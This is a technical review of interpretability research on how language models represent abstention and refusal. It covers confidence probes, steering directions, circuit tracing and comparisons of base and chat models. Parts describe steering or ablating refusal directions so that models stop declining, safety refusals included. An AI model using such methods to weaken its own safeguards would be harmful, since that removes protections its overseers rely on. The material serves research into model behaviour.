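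Che and colleagues trained the small Qwen model this way on the same mixture of questions that had made it stop answering. With a fixed confidence threshold, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the larger model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. They read the confidence from the model's hidden state with a trained linear probe, not from its replies, and did not test whether a model could learn to state it in words.

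## Is there a separate internal representation of abstention?

Che and colleagues could read a model's confidence from its hidden state, so a language model could abstain whenever that confidence falls below a threshold. If abstention is a separate concept, the model must also have features for abstaining. Researchers have looked for such features by tracing the steps that lead a model to decline one question, and by comparing its activations on many questions it should answer with those on many it should decline.

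### A default that known names switch off

The most detailed tracing is of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Features related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any user message activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

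When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* describes this as features for known entities suppressing a default refusal circuit. *Do I Know This Entity?* had already found features that detect whether a model recognises an athlete or a film.

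The researchers tested the circuit by changing its features by hand. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical". However, turning up the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and interesting effects generally required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. The circuit is therefore only part of the mechanism.

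It also suggests how some hallucinations happen. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for known entities, which suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model lacked the requested information. Inhibiting the known-entity features strongly enough made the model decline.

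This circuit partly fits both accounts. The "can't answer" features are separate from the features for particular answers, as the separate-concept account predicts. But recognizing the subject switches them off, and recognition is a rough form of confidence, so the circuit could be a confidence threshold. If so, the threshold is on familiarity with the subject rather than the probability of the answer. The "can't answer" features also activate when the assistant disputes a question's premise, so they cover more than missing knowledge.

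### What steering can show

For abstention, a direction is usually the difference between two averages of the activation x at a chosen layer:

r = mean(x, prompts to decline) − mean(x, prompts to answer)

Steering adds m·r̂ to x, where r̂ is r scaled to length one and m is the strength. A negative m pushes the model towards answering.

Suppose activations consisted of three numbers, and the two averages were (5, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 5). Their difference, (3, 0, −4), has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0, −0.8). Steering with a strength of 10 adds (6, 0, −8). Subtracting the averages cancels only what the two sets of prompts have in common, so if the first number tracks unfamiliar names and the third tracks the length of the question, the direction mixes the two and steering changes both. A direction found this way may therefore not represent abstention, even if it is called an "abstention direction".

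Steering also may not rule out the threshold account. If the model computes its abstain logit as w·x + b, steering adds the same amount, m(w·r̂), to that logit for every question. If the other logits stay the same, this has the same effect as moving a cut-off. Real networks are not linear after the steered layer, so the effect can differ between questions, but strong steering may still act much like a moved cut-off.

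In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama and Gemma models questions with passages that did or did not contain the answer, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage was insufficient. From many candidate directions, they kept the one that most raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Adding this direction at the highest strength tested made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction controls how often the models abstain, but at full strength it hardly affects which questions they decline.

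### Matched prompts for three reasons to decline

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used matched prompts to reduce stray differences between them. For ambiguity, one pair asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without specifying the 2006 version. For missing knowledge, one pair asked about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the author of *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. For safety, the researchers paired harmful requests with benign ones that used the same sentence frame. They computed each direction from 64 pairs in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and tested it on 128 others.

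Steering in the early layers often garbled the text. In the middle layers, adding a direction could raise abstention both on questions the model should decline and on questions it should answer. Subtracting the direction lowered abstention. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect. Directions from matched prompts worked better than directions from separately collected datasets, which suggests that matching removed irrelevant differences.

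Some of the changes look like changes in judgement. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, with no bill identified, Qwen confidently gave a wrong answer. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. When asked about the last no-hitter by the "Eco Tough-Guys", the unsteered model correctly replied that they were not a recognised baseball team. With the missing-knowledge direction subtracted, it invented a date.

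Subtracting one direction could also change the model's answers to questions associated with another. For example, the model named an author for the national anthem of Pineworth, a fictional country, when the ambiguity direction was subtracted. The researchers measured the overlap between directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the most effective layers, the similarity was 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 between missing knowledge and safety, and 0.092 between ambiguity and safety.

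Those values are small but far above chance. Cosines between random vectors in d dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, and the three similarities are roughly 8, 10 and 5 standard deviations above zero. The square of each cosine, which is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, is still only 2.7%, 3.6% and 0.8%.

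A small overlap can still matter when steering is strong. Adding 16 units along the ambiguity direction moves an activation 16 × 0.163, or 2.6 units, along the missing-knowledge direction. The directions had noticeable effects even at low strengths, so this overlap could explain some of each direction's effect on the other directions' questions. The calculation is approximate because the vectors come from different layers (20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for safety).

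Random vectors are also a lenient baseline. A model's activations do not vary equally in all 2,560 dimensions, so two contrasts between sets of questions may overlap for reasons unrelated to abstaining, such as unusual wording. A stricter test would compare the abstention directions with a direction for an irrelevant contrast, such as questions about films versus questions about rivers.

Being able to control abstention also does not always mean being able to detect the reason for it. The researchers measured how well each pair of prompt types separated in activation space, relative to the spread within each type. Questions about real and invented things became better separated in the middle layers, where steering worked best. Clear and ambiguous questions did not, but steering along the ambiguity direction still changed the model's behaviour there.

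### One direction from three kinds of unanswerable question

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* looked for what different kinds of unanswerable question have in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it computed one direction from passages that lack the answer, one from unsolvable mathematics problems and one from questions with false premises. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57.

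They then used singular value decomposition to find the single vector that best fits all three directions. This vector captured 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with the 33% expected if the three were perpendicular and 100% if they were identical. Averaging the three directions would have given almost the same vector.

The researchers tested the vector on answerable questions that each model had answered without steering. With the vector added, the models abstained on 78% to 100% of the questions from the three source datasets. On TriviaQA questions, which were not used to compute the vector, they abstained on 88% to 93%, compared with 1% to 13% for a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the shared vector cut abstention on unanswerable questions from 100% to between 2% and 41%. A random vector also reduced it, to between 56% and 84%, so part of the drop was not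 specific to the shared vector.

A vector 5% as long as a typical activation was enough in Gemma, but the one added in Llama and Qwen was 65% as long. As with the unknown-name feature in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, such strong steering could reveal a control that the model rarely uses this heavily.

The replies are more puzzling than the rates. One TriviaQA question asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the shared vector added, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person, Qwen answered "no one" and called the premise false, and Gemma called it a trick question and claimed that neither man had children.

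These replies are all confident false claims about history, closer to wrongly choosing "none of the above" than to saying "I don't know". They count towards the abstention rate because the researchers told the language model judging them to treat any denial of a question's premise as an abstention. The 88% to 93% rate therefore doesn't show how often the steered models said they didn't know.

The judge also recorded whether a reply attempted an answer. On the three source datasets, Qwen abstained without attempting an answer in 28% of cases and combined abstention with an answer in another 60%. Of the 180 replies that did both, 173 rejected the premise instead of hedging. Llama abstained without attempting an answer in 97% of cases and Gemma in 83%. But this split does not separate doubt from denial, since a model can deny that an event happened without attempting an answer.

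Steering along each of the three original directions separately gives a clue to what it encodes. The researchers gave Llama a passage about a computer network that had installed one of the first production OC-48c links in February 1999, then asked what the network installed that year. With the missing-evidence direction added, Llama replied that the text had no information about the network installing any OC-48c links in 1999. With the mathematics direction, it replied that the question was too vague. With the false-premise direction, it replied that this might be a trick question about a non-existent network.

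Steering with each direction produced the complaint that would suit questions in that direction's dataset. In the first case, Llama named the correct answer while denying it, so the steering had not simply erased the answer. These examples suggest that the directions make a model treat a sound question as defective in a particular way, rather than lowering its confidence in general.

Adding the vector shared by the three raised the abstention rate from 8–14% to 64–90% on short conversational openers, which give no reason to decline. The researchers therefore leave open whether the vector reflects a mechanism specific to abstention or a general tendency to withhold a response.

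### Lack of knowledge and safety

Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, concludes that the same dominant direction does not control both safety refusal and abstention for lack of knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B. Across the model's layers, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two behaviours averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. If the model had a single concept of declining, the directions should be similar. Intervening on the safety direction changed abstention for lack of knowledge only from 0.82 to 0.88, a difference that could be chance.

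*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* found a higher similarity between its shared vector and a safety direction: 0.25 in the same Llama model and 0.68 in Gemma. The two studies used different prompts, which can change the result considerably, as Du and Hu (2026) show in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. They computed a direction for mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer and compared it with a safety direction in 11 models. The average similarity was 0.24 in the full activations. It fell to 0.10 when they removed the main ways activations varied among answerable questions, such as by topic and format, so much of the apparent overlap had little to do with declining to answer.

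There is also evidence that abstention and safety refusal share part of their internal representation. In contrast to Aaliyan, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds a dominant direction common to both behaviours, with features specific to each emerging in the final layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along geometrically distinct refusal directions works like a single control. The directions differ mostly in how the model declines, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context. Abstention and safety refusal overlap enough that changing one can affect the other.

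### Recognising a bad question or deciding to decline

The main objection to calling these vectors abstention directions is that most of them come from differences between questions. A vector that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may encode unanswerability, an unfamiliar name or low confidence rather than the decision to abstain. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the meaning of its directions is unresolved.

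Replacing *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel changes how familiar the name is, how confident the model can be and whether it should answer, so matched prompts don't separate these factors. Changing abstention by steering doesn't show that the vector represents abstention either, since Kumaran and colleagues also changed abstention with a vector built from confidence.

Lavi and colleagues' direction detects unanswerable questions well. On the dataset it came from, it caught about 84% of them in Llama and 82% in Gemma, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On other datasets, its detection rate fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for the classifier. But these scores measure how well the direction identifies unanswerable questions, not whether the model declined to answer them. A direction could score perfectly even if it had no effect on what the model wrote.

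The detector also worked best with a different cut-off for each dataset. Even with these cut-offs, its F1 score was only 59% to 62% on questions with false premises, compared with 71% to 79% on a set that included subjective and philosophical questions. The vector therefore seems to represent some reasons for having no answer better than others, which would be odd if it represented a general decision to abstain.

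Du and Hu tested the objection more directly. A single direction separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.94 before the models wrote anything. Yet the models often answered the impossible questions anyway, for example by giving 0 as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Du and Hu then computed a second direction from the impossible questions alone, by comparing activations on questions where the model's reply mentioned the problem with activations on those where it simply answered. Because every question was impossible, answerability could not explain the difference.

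If recognising an impossible question were the same as deciding not to answer it, the two directions should be nearly identical. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.40 in three models and ranged from 0.16 to 0.59 across mathematics and programming, which is well above chance but far below 1, the value for identical directions. The true similarity may be somewhat higher, because noise in the averages makes the estimated directions look less alike. The second direction may also still reflect differences between the questions, because the replies that noticed a problem may have come from the more obvious cases. Division by zero, for example, is probably easier to notice than an undefined cotangent.

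Steering along the recognition direction could make the models point out a problem or stop doing so. In the clearest cases, the share of replies it changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with a random vector. Recognition can therefore influence the response, though without steering it often doesn't. Du and Hu call this a failure of routing, meaning the model has the information but does not pass it to the part that would act on it. A language model assigned most of the labels for these replies, and people checked only some of them. The replies that pointed out a problem almost never used standard refusal language. As in the Cleopatra example, when the models did not answer, they mostly made a claim about the question instead.

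*abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an even wider gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The post's counts also imply that it abstained on 27% of the answerable ones, so whether it abstained was almost unrelated to what the probe found. The unanswerable questions that the model answered were, on average, slightly further towards the probe's unanswerable side than those it declined.

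This evidence is weaker than Du and Hu's. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones were written separately, so the probe could have relied on differences in wording. Many of the unanswerable questions were subjective or hypothetical, so discussing them is not necessarily a mistake. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and the author checked only 15 of its judgements by hand.

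Aaliyan found a similar gap by intervening on the model. A probe detected missing knowledge with an accuracy of 1.00, but removing the corresponding direction had only a weak effect. This is compatible with the strong effects of subtracting a direction, because subtraction can shift activations much further than removal does. Suppose unanswerable questions average +5 along a direction and answerable ones average −5. Removing the direction sets both to 0, while subtracting 16 moves the unanswerable questions to −11, far beyond where answerable questions normally lie. The model may also carry the same information in other directions, which removal leaves intact.

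Together, these results are better evidence that models represent defects in questions than that they represent a decision to abstain. Researchers could look for the decision by keeping the question fixed and changing only the stated penalty for a wrong answer. The model's confidence in its answer should stay roughly the same while the best choice between answering and abstaining changes. A direction computed from that contrast would also encode the wording of the penalty, so researchers would have to check that it still predicted abstention when the instructions were rephrased.

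## Does abstention training create new representations or reuse old ones?

Researchers found most of the directions described in the previous section by studying finished models, so their results can't show when those directions arose. A language model starts as a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Chat training then teaches it to follow instructions and, usually, to decline some of them. Abstention training may connect features the base model already has, such as those for unfamiliar names, to a reply like "I don't know", or it may create new features. Comparing a model before and after training can help distinguish these possibilities, although in most such comparisons the training changes much more than the abstain option.

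### Features for unknown names in a base model

*Do I Know This Entity?* looked for such features in the base versions of Gemma 2. The researchers had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and treated each direction as a candidate feature.

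A feature's score was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did, or the reverse for known-name features. To avoid features that worked for only one kind of name, such as film titles, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-name feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

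The researchers then tested these base-model features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Adding the known-name feature lowered them slightly, and could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The vectors they added were about twice as long as a typical activation. The researchers also tried an intervention that did not depend on such strong steering. They edited the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown-name direction d. A layer that would have written w now writes w − (w·d)d. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and w is (5, 10), then w·d is 11 and the layer writes (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along d. Refusals fell sharply, so the chat model seems to rely on this direction when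 it declines. However, the researchers used random features as a control only for the steering, not for this edit.

They conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The results support this for unfamiliar names, but the dictionary came from the base model, so the search could not have found features that chat training created. Chat training could have reused the existing mechanism and also built new features.

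A chat model may also inherit part of what it needs for confidence from its base model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On six datasets, a probe trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well on the chat version's activations as one trained on the chat version, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. However, these probes were trained to classify statements already in the prompt, not to detect when the model should decline a question.

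### Before and after refusal training

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used a more controlled comparison, with 213 sets of four prompts that shared a topic and format. For example, a prompt asking how to find someone's phone number calls for a knowledge refusal if the person is invented, and a safety refusal if the person is real and the number is private. The other two prompts in each set are controls, which replace these targets with ones the model can safely answer about.

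They trained chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first to refuse questions beyond their knowledge and then to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Before and after this training, they computed a knowledge direction and a safety direction, each from the difference between refusal prompts and their controls. They also trained a probe for each type of refusal and tested it on the other type.

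| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between knowledge and safety directions | 0.794 → 0.745 | 0.789 → 0.750 | 0.711 → 0.699 |
| Accuracy of knowledge probe | 0.947 → 0.960 | 0.962 → 0.962 | 0.962 → 0.956 |
| Accuracy of safety probe | 0.818 → 0.834 | 0.816 → 0.858 | 0.856 → 0.861 |
| Safety probe tested on knowledge prompts | 0.847 → 0.854 | 0.805 → 0.847 | 0.859 → 0.863 |
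| Knowledge probe tested on safety prompts | 0.589 → 0.631 | 0.580 → 0.597 | 0.586 → 0.595 |

The training changed behaviour a lot. On TriviaQA, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 30.3% to 11.6%, while its right answers fell only from 45.3% to 44.8%. The internal measures barely changed. The angle between the two directions widened by one to four degrees, and the knowledge probe's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. We would expect this if training reused existing features.

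But the choice of prompts weakens this evidence. The researchers kept a set of prompts only if all six models, three before abstention training and three after, refused both problem prompts and answered both controls. So abstention training added no refusals on these prompts that a new feature could explain. The models had already learned to refuse during chat training, and the knowledge probe was so accurate at the start that it had little room to improve.

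The cosines also compare two directions within the same model, so they would not change if training rotated both directions in the same way. A more direct test would compare each model's knowledge direction before and after training.

The safety probes worked fairly well on knowledge prompts, but the knowledge probes did little better than chance on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more on a component that both types share. A simpler explanation is that a knowledge probe can succeed by detecting invented targets, which doesn't work when all the targets are real. The asymmetry existed before the refusal training and barely changed after it.

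### Why the alignment depends on the prompts

These cosines are far above the 0.19 that *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports between missing knowledge and safety. Differences in the prompts could cause such a gap. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length t specific to that type of refusal, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine between the two directions is then 1/(1 + t²), which is 0.8 when t is 0.5 and 0.2 when t is 2. Prompts that make the specific parts longer can therefore produce a low cosine even if the shared part stays the same.

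The study that found 0.19 used trivia questions for its knowledge pairs and instructions for its safety pairs, so the two contrasts had little in common. In the matched sets, both types of refusal responded to the same kinds of request, and the researchers made both controls by swapping in an answerable, harmless target. Every matched pair also contrasted a refusal with an answer, so both directions include whatever leads up to a refusal. The first study did not select its prompts by how the model responded.

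Some of the knowledge prompts were about topics such as surveillance and malware, so they may also have activated safety features. The higher cosines were measured at the layer where alignment was greatest, while the cosine of 0.19 is between directions from two layers chosen for their steering effects. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, and neither is a fixed property of refusal in language models.

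### Changes near the output

Training might leave most of the network unchanged and alter only how the last layers turn its features into a reply. In the matched-prompt study, researchers isolated the part of the final knowledge direction that safety refusals do not share, then measured how far knowledge and safety refusals each moved activations along it. In the models with extra refusal training, both measurements stayed near zero for most of the network and separated only in the last layers.

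They also translated the final directions into words using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to internal activations. The shared direction promoted "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions promoted "presently" for knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. The researchers infer that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason.

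Measuring against a direction from the final layer makes the split more likely to appear late in the network, but the pattern also appeared with directions from earlier layers. Part of the pattern may still reflect the size of activations, which tends to grow through a network and which this measure doesn't correct for. The researchers plotted the split only for the models with extra training, so the result doesn't show that this training caused the split.

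In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found a late effect. They added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions. Three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. A random word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

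To locate the effect, the researchers applied the logit lens to three versions of Olmo-3-7B: the base model, one trained on examples of instructions, and one trained from the base with reinforcement learning. They conclude that the middle layers preserve the correct answer, later layers override it with "Unknown", and this behaviour emerges through instruction training. If so, training mainly changed the readout, which is consistent with the threshold account. But the logit lens detects information only in a form that predicts words. Information usually takes that form in later layers, so the method could miss changes to earlier features.

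Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention does not reflect genuine uncertainty, because the models got about 66% of the declined questions right when the option was removed. But without the option, their accuracy on all the questions was about 79%, which implies roughly 86% on those they had not declined, so the declined questions were harder. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.3, declining a question with a 66% chance of success is correct.

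### Features specific to chat models

Other comparisons have found features that seem to exist only after chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature has a single activation value on a given text, but a separate direction in each model. If its direction in the base model has near-zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

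The original crosscoder penalised the length of directions, which could shrink a weak but real base-model direction to zero. Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well each apparently new feature explained the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features the original method marked as chat-only failed the check. A version without the penalty produced chat-only features that mostly passed. These included features for harmful requests, false claims by the user, missing information and the limits of the model's knowledge.

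These features also affected the output. When Minder and colleagues put the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, the predictions differed from the chat model's. Adding the more chat-specific half of the features removed 50% of this difference near the start of the reply, compared with 6% for the other half. The test covered many aspects of chat behaviour together, so it doesn't measure how much the features for declining contributed.

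This is compatible with reuse, since chat training could add a feature for declining and connect it to an older feature for unfamiliar names. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar arrangement, in which "can't answer" features respond to features for names.

The chat-only features may not be new, either. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active on different text. Suppose the base model has a feature for false statements that is active when a newspaper corrects an error, and chat training also makes it active on a user's mistaken claim. A crosscoder allows only one activation value for both models, so it may represent the new use as a separate, chat-only feature. This is plausible because 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on the special tokens that structure a conversation.

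In studies of safety refusal, training appears to reuse a direction from the base model but also change it. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to the chat version, which then refused 8% of harmless requests. It refused 100% when they added the direction computed in the chat version itself, which suggests that training changed the direction. But *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that harmful prompts already moved base models' activations towards the chat models' refusal direction, while harmless ones did not.

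Both can be true if harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways inside a base model, and the chat model's refusal direction captures only one of them. The average difference in the base model would then point mostly in a different direction. Chat training could make refusals depend on a distinction the base model already represents.

### When a new readout is not enough

If the necessary features already exist, a small network trained on them should be enough for good confidence estimates. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested this using LLaMA-2 and Mistral models and about 20,000 graded answers. One method trained a small network on the model's last-layer features without changing them. Other methods used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable adjustments to the model's weights, so the features could change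 too.

The frozen features were enough to beat existing confidence scores on multiple-choice questions, but the features had to change to get good results on open-ended questions. Even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, the best LoRA method did better on open-ended questions than the frozen-feature method trained on open-ended ones.

The frozen features also did about as well as general-purpose text embeddings from other models, so the readout may have mostly learned which kinds of questions are hard. This is evidence against the simplest form of reuse, in which training only adds a readout to the last layer.

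The comparison with the frozen-feature method is weaker evidence that LoRA created new information, since that method could use only the last layer. Earlier layers may have held a better signal that LoRA carried to the last layer. Training on about 1,000 graded answers also gave nearly as much benefit as training on 20,000, which is easier to explain if training adjusted existing features than if it built new ones.

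Kapoor and colleagues also found that training lowered confidence on unanswerable questions, even though it focused on questions with a single known answer. Their models learned to estimate confidence rather than to abstain, so a change in features here is compatible with the threshold account. In the 2026 study of TruthRL, a refitted probe could still find errors in the hidden states after accuracy training, so a new readout is sometimes enough to detect them.

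### What a clean test would require

Training without an abstain option can also change the relevant features. *SEAT* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B chat model on invented facts. Before fine-tuning, the model's activations clearly separated common knowledge from fictitious facts. Afterwards, plots showed no separation between facts the model knew and other invented facts it had never learned, and the model answered confidently where it would previously have abstained. A difference in features before and after abstention training could therefore come from the additional training alone.

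A clean test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions with the same amount of computation, but let only one copy decline to answer. Reinforcement learning makes this fairly easy, because the designer can change only the reward for declining. With supervised examples, the copy that must answer needs some other target wherever the first copy is trained to say "I don't know". Giving it the correct answer would teach it facts that the first copy doesn't learn.

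Researchers could then apply a probe trained on the original model to detect unanswerable questions to both copies. If the probe worked equally well on both and refitting did not improve it, that would support the view that abstention training reuses old representations. If refitting revealed additional information only in the copy that could decline, training with the abstain option probably added that information.

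Researchers could also freeze the forced-choice copy and train only an abstain readout on its features. If this readout matched the risk of the copy trained with the abstain option at equal coverage, then abstaining well did not require training the features with that option. The test questions should include some that the original model answered wrongly and the abstain-trained copy declines, since those are where the behaviour changed. Repeating each kind of training run several times would show how much the features vary by chance.

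Directions are harder to compare in image classifiers trained from scratch, because two networks can encode the same information in differently rotated features. Comparing what probes can extract from each network would avoid this problem.

Several studies come close to answering this question. Wei and colleagues trained Llama models that differed in whether declining was worth more than an error, but they reported results only on the models' replies. *AbstentionBench* (2025) evaluated Tülu 3 models saved at successive stages of training from a Llama base. The first stage sharply reduced how often the model abstained when a question lacked necessary context, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced abstention again. These results also concern behaviour, and the training data changed between stages.

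In vision, Rabanser and Papernot compared the information about errors in the features of ordinary and Self-Adaptive Training networks, using the same images. But Self-Adaptive Training also changes the targets for the ordinary classes, so the abstain output was not the only difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that learning to detect unknown images can change the features a classifier uses, but their training added new images as well as a new output. None of these studies meets all the conditions, and no published experiment seems to.
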